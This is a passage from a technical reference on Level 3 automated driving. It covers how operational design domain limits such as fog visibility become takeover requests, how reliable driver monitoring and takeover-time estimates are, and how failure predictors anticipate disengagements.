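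The table has no row for the permit's final exclusion, weather that impairs the system's performance. A rain gauge can measure rainfall, but applying the exclusion also requires assessing how much the rain impairs the system. A manufacturer could assess this in advance, by testing in different amounts of rain and setting a limit, or the car could assess it continuously while driving, which requires the kind of estimate this reference covers.

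### Turning an attribute into a trigger

Turning a condition in an ODD description into a takeover request takes a lot of work, as the example of visibility shows. Suppose the ODD requires at least 150 metres of visibility at 130 km/h (all figures in this example are illustrative). This distance is reasonable because a car at that speed, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², needs about 148 metres to stop.

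#### Choosing a measurable quantity

No sensor on the car measures visibility directly, but a camera can estimate it from the way fog reduces contrast. If the contrast of an object seen from close up is C₀, its contrast at distance d is roughly

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−kd)

where k is larger in thicker fog. If visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, it equals ln(20)/k, or about 3/k.

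Suppose the camera measures a contrast of 60% between the road and a lane marking 20 metres ahead, and 33% for one 60 metres ahead. Then k is ln(0.60/0.33)/40, or about 0.015 per metre, and visibility is about 200 metres. The calculation assumes both markings are equally bright. If fresher paint on the distant marking raises its measured contrast to 36%, the estimate rises to 235 metres although the fog is the same.

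#### Setting a limit with a margin

A system that issued its request at a reading of 150 metres would often be too late, because the reading may be too high and the fog may thicken before the fallback user takes over. This example assumes that tests against a reference instrument found overestimates of up to 20%, and that visibility falls by 2 metres per second in gradually forming fog. It also assumes that the software waits 2 seconds to confirm a reading, and that the car then has to drive for the 10 seconds Regulation 157 normally requires before a minimal risk manoeuvre.

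In those 12 seconds visibility can fall by 24 metres, so the real visibility must be at least 174 metres when the reading first crosses the limit. To allow for a 20% overestimate, the engineer sets the limit at 1.2 × 174, or about 209 metres. If nobody responds, visibility will be no lower than 150 metres when the manoeuvre begins, and the distance the car needs will shrink as it slows.

This margin makes the system less useful. When the camera underestimates visibility by 20%, the car issues the request at an actual visibility of about 261 metres, well within the range it could handle. Better measurement can reduce these unnecessary requests, but lowering the limit alone would use up the margin.

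#### Adding a delay

Spray from a passing lorry can push the reading below 209 metres for half a second. The 2-second confirmation time keeps such dips from triggering a takeover request, which the system could not withdraw under Regulation 157. At 130 km/h the car travels 72 metres in those 2 seconds, so the margin had to include the delay.

The system could start slowing down at the first low visibility reading, since this is easy to reverse, and ask the driver to take over only if the reading stays low. A second, higher limit can prevent the feature from switching off and on repeatedly. For example, the system might not offer to drive again until visibility has stayed above 250 metres for a minute.

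#### Deciding how early to ask

The margin depends on fog thickening at a steady rate. A fog bank with a sharp edge can cut visibility from 300 metres to 80 in a few seconds, and a camera that infers fog from nearby lane markings may not detect it until the car is inside. By the end of the confirmation time, visibility would be below the 150-metre limit, so the car would have to slow down on its own during the takeover request.

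Only information from further ahead could make the takeover request earlier. A weather service or another car might report fog 3 km away, which would give a car at 130 km/h about 83 seconds before reaching it. But the report could be wrong or out of date, and if the fog has already lifted, the request is a false alarm. The system has to balance an early warning from an unreliable source against a late one from its own camera. A fixed rule can express that choice, for example by accepting only reports less than five minutes old, but someone has to choose the age limit.

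### Limits that the car cannot measure

For some attributes, such as road grip, no practical sensor gives a timely reading. A car can measure grip by braking hard or by detecting wheel slip, but by then it is already on the slippery surface. The usual substitute is air temperature, which is only loosely related to ice. A limit of 3 °C would exclude many dry winter days and still miss ice on a bridge when the air is at 4 °C and the road surface is below zero.

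The car may have to rely on a map to detect roadworks and missing barriers, but the map shows the road as it was when last surveyed. If a barrier has been removed since then, a system that relies on the map will wrongly report that it is still inside its operational design domain.

The visibility calculation above measures fog but can miss a thin film of dirt on the lens. It uses the ratio between two contrasts, and the dirt reduces both by about the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. The system still reports 200 metres, which is correct for the fog, but the camera may be unable to pick out a motorcycle at half that distance. Detecting this problem requires a separate check of the lens.

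The description omits other conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WMG pointed out in April 2026 that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour. A manufacturer can describe traffic density and the types of road user without saying how closely drivers follow one another or how suddenly they change lanes. The monitor has no limit to check for these behaviours, although they affect how much time the car has to react.

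A Level 2 system can rely on the driver to notice what it misses, but at Level 3 the driver may not be watching the road when the car fails to detect that it is reaching the limit of its operational design domain (ODD).

### Inside the ODD but outside the validation data

A system's operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions in which it may drive. These can differ greatly from the conditions covered by its validation data, even if the ODD description is accurate and the car can measure every attribute in it.

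Combinations of conditions account for much of the difference. Suppose a manufacturer records 10,000 hours of driving inside the ODD, of which 5% is in light rain, 4% at low sun and 10% close behind a lorry. If these conditions occur independently, all three coincide for only 2 hours. They may be related, since low sun and wet roads are both common in winter, but the total would still be small.

Those 2 hours can't support much of a conclusion. When testers see no failures in T hours, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/T. Ten thousand hours without a failure would therefore suggest a rate below about 3 in 10,000 hours across the validation routes as a whole. For the combination of rain, low sun and a lorry, 2 hours without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 per hour. A driver who commutes east behind lorries on wet winter mornings could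 encounter 2 hours of this combination in a week.

A shared format for ODDs could at least expose such gaps. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development and testing, intends its OpenODD format to let engineers quantify how often each attribute value occurs and how well a vehicle performs against its ODD. Engineers could use these figures to test more in thinly covered conditions, or to narrow the ODD until the evidence improves. But counts for single attributes would not be enough, because in the example above, 500 hours of rain, 400 of low sun and 1,000 behind lorries all look adequate separately.

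The same problem can arise when a manufacturer deploys an approved system in a new area. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes proposed wording under which a new area may fall within the existing ODD, unchanged, if the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour differ from those for which the manufacturer has demonstrated compliance, the safety case needs an amendment. The evidence supporting an ODD can therefore become insufficient even when its wording stays the same. The proposal makes the manufacturer responsible for noticing this, since the car's own monitor would find every listed attribute within its limits.

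#### Triggering conditions and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise although no part has broken. For example, a camera that meets its specification may still miss a grey lorry against a grey sky because the specification or the software was inadequate for that scene. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is whatever in the scene exposes the weakness, here the lorry's colour and the light behind it.

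Engineers using the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. If a known scenario is hazardous, engineers can improve the system or exclude the scenario from the ODD. For example, a manufacturer that finds its camera fails when low sun reflects off wet tarmac could require the sun to be at least 10 degrees above the horizon whenever the road is wet. The triggering condition would then become an ordinary ODD limit, monitored by a sensor and set with a margin.

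Developers cannot write such a rule for a hazardous scenario they haven't discovered. ISO 21448 therefore also calls for a search for unknown scenarios, using methods such as analysis, varied simulation and long road tests, until the remaining risk is acceptably low. The search can reveal a class of hazards but cannot show that none is left, and a rare combination of conditions with only 2 hours of validation data is a likely place for one to remain.

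### What a rule-based monitor can detect

A monitor that uses only rules can handle a large share of takeover requests. It can detect the end of the approved road, nightfall, rain above a set rate, a failed sensor or a missing position signal without estimating the probability of failure. Engineers can test each rule separately and explain to an authority why it produced a request. When the car reaches the edge of its map, a confidence estimate would add little information and could itself be wrong.

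Rules also cover cases in which an estimate would be least trustworthy. If a manufacturer has never validated its system in snow, the estimated failure probability in snow is untested and may be misleadingly low. A rule that ends automation at the first reliable sign of snow does not depend on that estimate.

Such a monitor does not detect a car in difficulty when every attribute is within its limits, as with the earlier combination of low sun, spray and worn markings. An engineer could add a rule for that combination once someone had identified it, but ten attributes already give 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Each additional rule would also exclude some driving that the car could have handled. An estimate based on the whole scene could, in principle, respond to a combination that no rule covers, though whether it responds correctly depends on how well it is calibrated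 for that combination.

Rules are also vulnerable to distribution shift because their margins come from validation data. For example, if ageing increases the camera's largest overestimate from 20% to 30%, the reading may not fall to the 209-metre limit until real visibility is about 161 metres. Twelve seconds later, visibility may be down to 137 metres, below the 150 metres the ODD requires, so the request would come too late even though the system had followed the rule.

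This error is much easier to find than a badly calibrated failure probability. A technician can park an older car beside a reference visibility meter on a few foggy mornings and compare the readings. Checking an estimated 1% failure risk would require a larger test.

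## Judging whether the driver can take over in time

A well-timed takeover request is useless if the driver cannot act on it, so the car has to estimate whether the driver can respond and how many seconds they will need. Driver monitoring is meant to show whether they can respond, and research on takeover times gives some idea of how long they will take. Both estimates have errors, which can grow when the people who drive the car differ from those who took part in the tests.

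### What a monitoring system measures

A seat sensor can detect that someone is in the driver's seat, and a steering wheel sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but someone asleep with a hand on the wheel would trigger both. To tell whether the person is awake and what they are doing, a car needs a more informative sensor, usually a camera.

Software finds the driver's face and eyes in each camera image, then estimates how far the eyelids are open, where the eyes are pointing, and how the head and body are positioned. Closed eyes in a single image may only be a blink, so the software also uses measurements over a longer period. It might calculate the share of the past minute in which the eyes were closed, or the time since the driver last looked at the road. Another model combines these measurements into a conclusion, for example that the driver is drowsy, is reading, or will need four seconds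 to take over.

Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, describe several models of this kind. One predicted takeover time continuously from how long drivers had kept their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal before the request. Another used gaze, heart rate and the skin's electrical response. Liang and colleagues warn that hidden factors may cause changes in such signals. For instance, a tense film scene could raise a driver's heart rate without affecting how fast they can take over.

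Errors also build up from one step to the next. If the software misjudges the eyelids, it may misjudge drowsiness, and then the predicted takeover time will be wrong too.

### Missed drivers and false alarms

A monitor can mistakenly accept a driver who is unable to respond or raise an alarm about one who is fine. Suppose it checks 10,000 half-minute periods, and the driver is unavailable in 100 of them (all figures are illustrative). It detects 95 of those 100, a sensitivity of 95%, and correctly accepts the driver in 98% of the other 9,900, which is its specificity. The monitor has raised 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 32%.

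Sensitivity alone would be a poor regulatory requirement, because a system that warned constantly would score 100%. Adding specificity or positive predictive value would expose such a system, but each has its own difficulty.

Positive predictive value is closest to what drivers experience, but it depends on how often they are unavailable. If drivers were unavailable in only 10 of the 10,000 periods, the same monitor's positive predictive value would fall to about 5%. In a staged test where half the periods showed a sleeping driver, it would be 98%. A manufacturer could therefore pass such a test with a system whose alarms would mostly be false on the road. Specificity doesn't depend on how often drivers are unavailable, but measuring it well requires long recordings of ordinary, attentive drivers, and the result depends on which drivers took part.

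False alarms matter for safety as well as comfort, since drivers who get used to them may trust later requests less.

### Whether the monitor's confidence can be trusted

A monitoring model usually names what the driver is doing and gives a confidence. If the confidence is calibrated, the car could use it to decide when to distrust the model. Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, tested calibration on Drive&Act, a dataset of people performing 34 activities in a vehicle cabin, such as eating, reading a magazine or taking a laptop out of a backpack. They used two existing neural networks, I3D and P3D, to identify the activity in clips of 64 video frames.

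To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the clips into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of clips in each band:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of clips in band k and N is the total. Suppose the clips fall into two bands. The network averages 98% confidence on 800 clips and is right on 85% of them. It averages 70% confidence on the other 200 and is right on 65%. The ECE is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4 percentage points.

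Both networks were overconfident. On the test clips from the main camera, I3D had an error of about 16% and P3D about 21%. Roitberg and colleagues then tried two corrections that don't change which activity the network predicts.

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's internal scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If two activities have scores of 6 and 2, the network gives the higher-scoring one a confidence of 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers that to 88%. The other correction, which the researchers developed and named CARING, uses a small additional network to choose a different temperature for each clip, so it can reduce confidence more for clips that look difficult. The table gives the calibration errors for I3D on the test clips.

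| Correction | All activities | Rare activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.97% | 43.32% |
| Temperature scaling | 8.55% | 32.38% |
| CARING | 6.02% | 23.60% |

The overall improvement is large, but rare activities remain badly calibrated. The dataset has 2,797 examples of sitting still and only 19 of taking a laptop from a backpack, so the overall figure mostly reflects common activities. I3D recognised sitting still 95% of the time, with an average confidence of 98%. It never recognised a laptop being taken from a backpack, yet its average confidence on those clips was 85%, and it was still 70% after correction with CARING. A fallback user who is allowed to use a laptop while the car drives could easily be taking it from a backpack just before a takeover request.

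A correction can also weaken on new data. The researchers fitted both corrections on validation clips, where CARING reduced I3D's error to about 3%. The error was twice as high on the test clips, even though these came from the same dataset and camera. Clips from the cars people actually drive would probably differ more from the validation clips.

Roitberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cameras in the cabin. With a camera that showed only the face, I3D's average accuracy across activities fell from 63% to 42%, and plain temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error than CARING (6.8% versus 9.9%). They appear to have trained and calibrated a separate model for each camera. The comparison therefore supports recalibrating a monitor for its own camera, but it does not show what happens when a camera moves or ages after calibration.

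The researchers think an error below 10%, which they achieved for activities such as eating and reading, may be good enough for most applications. That may be reasonable for a comfort feature that drives more gently while someone drinks tea, but even a perfectly calibrated activity label would not be enough to judge whether a driver can take over. Their category of sitting still includes both people who are driving and people sitting with their hands off the wheel while the car drives itself, and these two groups may differ greatly in what they know about the road ahead.

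### Why an awake driver may not be ready

A driver can be wide awake and still need several seconds to put down a laptop, look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied situation awareness and spare capacity, which a check for wakefulness would miss. Situation awareness is how well the driver perceives the surroundings, understands them and predicts what will happen next. Spare capacity is the driver's ability to do the task minus what the task demands.

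In a simulator study of 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, greater situation awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones such as moving a hand to the wheel. Spare capacity had more influence on how well drivers carried out the manoeuvre and how they felt about it. A driver who had just glanced at the road might therefore grab the wheel quickly but still steer badly because the traffic was more than they could manage.

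Liang, Calvert and colleagues also used spare capacity to predict takeover time, apparently with data from the same 57 people. Adding 13 personal characteristics, including age, driving experience and trust in automation, to drivers' ratings of their own spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction. They conclude that monitoring a driver's current mental state may be more useful than building a detailed profile. But the drivers gave these ratings in a questionnaire after each takeover. To time its request, a car would have to estimate spare capacity beforehand from its sensors.

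*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, examined whether sensors could help judge a driver's ability to take over. Its 42 participants each completed 21 simulated takeovers with a 10-second warning, after mental tasks such as counting backwards from 3,000. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin response and eye movements for two minutes before each takeover request. Participants who reported a higher workload took longer to take over, and those who trusted the system more performed better. The sensor readings were only indirectly related to takeover quality, through these mental states.

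A monitor based on such signals would therefore have to estimate workload or trust from the sensors, then estimate performance from that estimate. The effect of trust is also unsettled. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that linked greater trust to slower takeovers and smaller safety margins, contrary to their own result.

Readiness also depends on the situation. Marberger and colleagues proposed measuring a driver's availability as the time budget minus the time the driver needs for a safe takeover. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) develops this idea further. By this measure, a driver who needs six seconds is available if the car can give ten seconds' warning, but not if it can give only five. A driver-facing camera can't determine availability alone, because the calculation also requires an estimate of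 how long the car can keep driving safely.

### When different people drive

The drivers in these experiments did not represent the general public. The experiment with 57 drivers required participants who could drive without glasses, because the eye tracker was a pair of glasses. Wang and colleagues had no participants over 53. They accepted only people who had never used an advanced driver assistance system, which would soon no longer be true of regular users of a Level 3 car.

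A change in the mix of drivers can raise a monitor's overall error rate even if its error rate for each group stays the same. This is an example of covariate shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor misses 5% of unavailable drivers who don't wear glasses and 20% of those who do. If 10% of the unavailable drivers in the validation data wore glasses, the overall miss rate would be 6.5%. If 40% of the unavailable drivers on the road wear them, it rises to 11%.

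The same calculation applies to face coverings, skin tones, age groups and seating postures whenever the error rate differs between groups. A manufacturer can find such differences by testing each group separately, but small groups give weak evidence. For example, a monitor that detected all 20 staged sleep episodes among drivers with face coverings could still be missing up to about 14% of such episodes (the upper 95% confidence limit).

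The same measurement can also mean different things for different drivers. A half-closed eye may be a sign of drowsiness in one driver but normal in another with heavy eyelids. A reclining posture may mean that a driver is asleep, or just that they are tall. This is concept shift, so no single correction to the monitor's confidence would suit every driver. A system could learn each person's usual appearance, but it would first need data from that person driving while alert, which a borrowed or rented car may not have.

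The effect of a driver population can be uncertain even in takeover research, as studies of age show. In one study that Liang and colleagues reviewed, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers. In another, older drivers averaged 3.41 seconds in heavy traffic and younger drivers 3.52, and the researchers found no significant effect of age. A system that automatically gave older drivers a longer warning might therefore help some of them but seem premature to others.

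### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. The 2.72-second average mentioned earlier comes from its 520 cases. Each case is the mean for one experimental condition, according to Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), who used the same data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*. If 30 people drove in a condition, their 30 takeovers appear as a single number.

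The range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds is therefore a range of averages and understates how much individuals differ. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, point out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual participants could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A model that predicts these averages accurately may still predict poorly how long a sleeping driver will take.

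The meta-analysis is more useful for identifying what slows drivers down. Zhang and colleagues found longer average takeover times when the situation was less urgent, when the driver was holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the driver had not yet done a takeover in the experiment. Drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect.

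The systematic review by Liang and colleagues reports takeover times for some of these conditions. In one study, people watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds on average after a visual request and 1.88 seconds when it came with a vibration. In another, younger drivers without a secondary task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. These differences are smaller than the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of about one second in most conditions.

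Takeover times also depend on urgency, which makes the results harder to use. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers in non-critical situations took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A driver who took 25 seconds may have been unable to respond sooner, or may have kept reading because nothing seemed wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend more research on this distinction between ability and motivation. If a manufacturer plans for average times from emergencies, drivers may respond more slowly than planned to an early request, because they may not feel any urgency before a danger is visible.

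### The slowest drivers

A time budget has to be long enough for drivers who take over slowly, and whatever slows the average driver may slow them much more. *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) examined this with 76 participants in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. They answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove at up to 55 mph (89 km/h), and received a takeover request 3, 6 or 9 seconds before an event. The five event types included roadworks, a pedestrian, and a stopped car that came into view late.

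Ordinary regression estimates how a condition changes the mean response time. Dinparastdjadid used quantile regression, which can estimate the change at any percentile, and applied it to the 15th, 50th and 85th. For the 85th percentile, the method assigns a penalty of 0.85 for each second a prediction is too low and 0.15 for each second it is too high. The total penalty is smallest when about 85% of drivers respond faster than the prediction and 15% respond more slowly.

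For the stopped car, the mean takeover time was 2.34 seconds, but the 85th percentile was 3.72. Across all conditions, the gap between the two ranged from 0.14 to 1.76 seconds. The conditions generally had a stronger effect on slow responses than on the median, particularly when the stopped car appeared in a visually demanding scene. A new warning sound could reduce the mean by half a second without helping the slowest drivers.

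Dinparastdjadid's results still provide little information about the slowest 1% of responses. Removing responses that came before the request, within 0.15 seconds of it or more than 12 seconds after it left 648 of 764 takeovers, or about 22 for each of 30 combinations of conditions. The 12-second cutoff may also have removed some of the slowest responses, which are the main concern, although the longest remaining one took only 6.47 seconds.

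To estimate the share of very slow takeovers, an engineer would normally have to fit a curve and extend it. A common choice for response times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is then

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / s)

where m is the median, s is the spread on the logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 3 seconds and a spread of 0.5, the value in brackets for 10 seconds is 2.41, so about 0.8% of drivers take longer than that. With a median of 5 seconds and a spread of 0.6, it is 1.16, and the share rises to about 12%. The table gives the result for other times. The medians and spreads are illustrative.

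| Time after the request | Not yet taken over (median 3 s, spread 0.5) | Not yet taken over (median 5 s, spread 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 79% | 94% |
| 5 s | 15% | 50% |
| 7 s | 4.5% | 29% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 12% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 3.4% |

With a two-second warning, most drivers in both groups would not take over in time. After ten seconds, the slower group has about 15 times as many drivers who have not yet taken over as the faster group, even though the groups' mean takeover times differ by only 2.6 seconds (6.0 and 3.4 seconds).

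A spread of 0.5 is realistic, since it roughly matches the mean and standard deviation for the stopped car in Dinparastdjadid's experiment. But the curve is only an approximation, and when fitted to those two figures it puts the 85th percentile at about 3.5 seconds instead of the observed 3.7. An error at the 1% level could be proportionally much larger, and few experiments include enough takeovers to detect it.

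A time budget can also become too short for more drivers when the driver population shifts toward the slower group. If that group made up 10% of drivers in the validation data, 2% of those drivers would need more than ten seconds, but if it made up 30% of the car's actual users, 4.3% of those users would.

An overconfident monitor has a similar effect. Suppose it gives a 95% probability that the driver belongs to the faster group. If that probability is accurate, the driver has a 1.4% chance of needing more than ten seconds to take over. If the true probability is 79%, an error about as large as I3D's before correction, the chance is 3.2%. The system would then rely on a prompt takeover more often than it should, even though its model of takeover times was correct for both groups.

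### From the simulator to the road

Most of this research took place in simulators, which could cause errors in both directions. Dinparastdjadid suggests that simulators may exaggerate long responses because participants have little to lose. The limited data from real cars is consistent with this. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator, because the drivers, systems and situations may also have differed.

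Drivers can also respond faster in a simulator than they would in everyday use. In the experiment with 57 drivers, participants practised for ten minutes beforehand and knew to expect each request, which came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A commuter might go for weeks without a request and then receive one in the middle of a film. In the meta-analysis, previous takeovers in an experiment were associated with faster responses, so that commuter could be slower than a participant on their ninth attempt.

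Differences between conditions in a simulator probably carry over to the road better than absolute response times do. If a vibration helps people notice a takeover request in a simulator, it is likely to help in a car too. It would be much riskier to conclude that 99% of a car's users will respond within ten seconds because 99% of participants did.

### Time to complete the manoeuvre

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes, but the danger may last longer. Wang and Zhou studied this on real roads, using 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these, they compared the lowest time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed) in the five seconds before and after the switch-off. It was lower afterwards in 78.5% of cases.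 In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

These figures show that a driver who has just taken control may still need time to make the situation safe. A fallback user who has been reading may need longer than these Level 2 drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road already. The figures don't prove that handing over control made the situation worse, since a car that is closing in would have kept getting closer for a moment whoever was driving. Many of the drivers also took over on their own initiative, so the data don't measure how drivers respond to a request.

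Liang, Calvert and van Lint ran an adaptive time budget experiment to find out how much extra time drivers need. The 57 participants drove at 100 km/h on a simulated motorway in three traffic densities while doing memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. The system always requested a takeover 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash scene. The researchers subtracted each driver's takeover time from those 7 seconds to get a measure they called the takeover buffer, so a driver who responded after 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 seconds.

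Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds reported the least risk, were most satisfied with their performance and braked more gently. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Heavier traffic made them feel more pressed for time and brake harder.

The link between buffer and performance is hard to interpret because the experiment did not vary the time budget. Under a fixed 7-second budget, a long buffer means the driver responded quickly. Quick drivers may have performed better because they had more time left, or because they were already more alert or skilled, so giving a slow driver a 5-second buffer might not produce the same result.

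One proposed rule sets the time budget at the predicted takeover time plus 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and plus 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Compared with a fixed 7-second budget, this rule had a 13% lower average error in matching the budgets participants said they wanted. But participants never drove with an adaptive budget, and the comparison did not assess safety.

The formula also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A small prediction error could therefore shorten the warning by almost a second. A product would need a smooth version of the formula, and probably a margin based on how wrong the prediction might be. Under Regulation 157's ten-second rule, the product could normally only lengthen the warning beyond ten seconds.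 The formula as it stands would do so for predicted takeover times above 4.7 seconds.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

A longer time budget requires the car to detect obstacles from farther away. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, but with the minimum detection range of 150 metres it may have only about 4.2 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Under the illustrative distributions above, 26% of the faster group and 62% of the slower group would not have started to steer or brake within that time, and the rest would have little or no buffer left.

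Driver monitoring cannot make up for such a late warning. It is more useful when the problem is further away or develops gradually, such as thickening fog or worsening lane markings. The car could then request a takeover earlier from a driver using a laptop than from one watching the road. If the laptop user is expected to need 6 seconds, the proposed rule gives a budget of 11.3 seconds, or 408 metres at 130 km/h. For a driver expected to need 10 seconds, the budget would be 15.3 seconds, or 553 metres. With a slower driver, the car therefore has to predict further ahead that it will be unable to drive safely.

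## Setting the failure probability that triggers a request

To base takeover requests on a forecast of failure, engineers must decide what counts as a failure, find evidence that predicts one, and choose the probability that triggers a request.

### What the system has to predict

The estimated failure probability has to cover the whole driving task within a stated time. An object detector's score covers only one object in one image. The car can detect a pedestrian with a score of 90% and still fail by misjudging where that pedestrian will walk. It can also overlook a parked car on the other carriageway without consequence.

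*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyzes simulated collisions by two end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In about 96% of the collisions, the model had detected the other road user before the impact. A monitor that looked only for missed detections would have caught very few of these failures. The scenarios were built to be dangerous, so the share on ordinary roads may differ.

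Engineers need many recorded examples to learn what precedes a failure, and serious crashes are too rare to provide them. Test drives produce far more disengagements, in which the automation switches off and the test driver takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the car detects the problem, from active ones, in which the driver steps in although the car has detected nothing. A predictor trained only on passive disengagements would mostly learn to predict the car's existing alarms. Active disengagements include failures the car did not detect, but also cases in which a cautious driver stepped in unnecessarily.

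### Evidence of an approaching failure

Detector scores are still useful as one input among several. If the scores for all vehicles ahead fall together, glare or spray may be degrading the camera image.

Disagreement between sensors or between networks is another warning sign. A lidar may report an obstacle where the camera shows an empty lane, or several separately trained networks (an ensemble) may plan different paths through the same scene. Agreement is less informative because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

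Errors in the car's estimated position matter when they are nearly as large as the free space beside it in the lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If its sideways position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the error exceeds 0.8 metres about 0.14% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, this rises to about 4.6% (all figures are illustrative).

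The car can also detect its own faults, such as a blocked lens, an overheating computer or a sensor that has stopped sending data. Many of these justify a request under a fixed rule, but a partial fault, such as a slightly dirty lens, may only raise the estimated risk.

Engineers can combine the evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose the failure probability is normally 0.1%, and that low detector scores and camera-lidar disagreement are each ten times as common before a failure as at other times. If the two signs are independent, seeing both raises the probability to about 9%. But if the same fog causes both, the second sign adds nothing, and the probability is about 1%. Engineers can avoid this double counting by training a model on recorded combinations of signs, provided the recordings contain enough failures.

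### Failure predictors that learn from past failures

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) presented an early predictor of this kind in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a camera-based driving model on one part and a failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third. The predictor needed its own data because a driving model makes unusually few errors on the data it learned from.

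Hecker and colleagues counted a failure whenever the model's steering angle or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. The predictor estimated whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. They then simulated handing control to a human at the riskiest moments and compared the result with handing over control at regular intervals. The table shows how much safety improved by their measure.

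| Share of time driven by the human | Failure: over 5° or 2 km/h | Failure: over 7° or 3 km/h | Failure: over 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

The predictor also did better than dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output changes. But a difference of 2 km/h from a human driver is hardly a failure in the ordinary sense, and the researchers suggest that noise in the recordings made failures harder to predict under the strictest definition. A car that hands over control for a quarter of the journey would also be little use as a Level 3 car.

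In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW, Kuhn (2022) used disengagements as failures and predicted them up to seven seconds ahead. Accuracy was 78.8% with the car's speed and other state data, 79.6% with its planned paths, 85.1% with camera images, and 89.1% with all three combined. Seven seconds ahead, the combined model detected over 86% of failures and raised false alarms in fewer than 15% of uneventful cases. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the method can recognise only kinds of situation it has seen before, which limits its value under distribution shift.

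In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a small monitor called SRP, which they attached to three existing driving models. SRP gives a risk score to each element in the model's internal description of other road users, the car's own plan and the map. It then combines the scores so that one high-scoring element can raise the total, but a large number of elements alone does not.

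The researchers trained SRP to predict whether the vehicle would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. They used 220 simulated routes, 132 for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing. The table shows the test results when SRP was allowed to raise false alarms in 5% of the moments that did not precede a failure.

| Driving model | Failures with a warning | Average warning time, counting misses as zero |
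|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

These warnings give far too little notice to a fallback user who is watching a film, though they might help the car brake sooner. The 5% false alarm rate is also high for a takeover request. In an hour of uneventful driving, it amounts to three minutes of alarm, or 90 separate alarms if each lasts two seconds.

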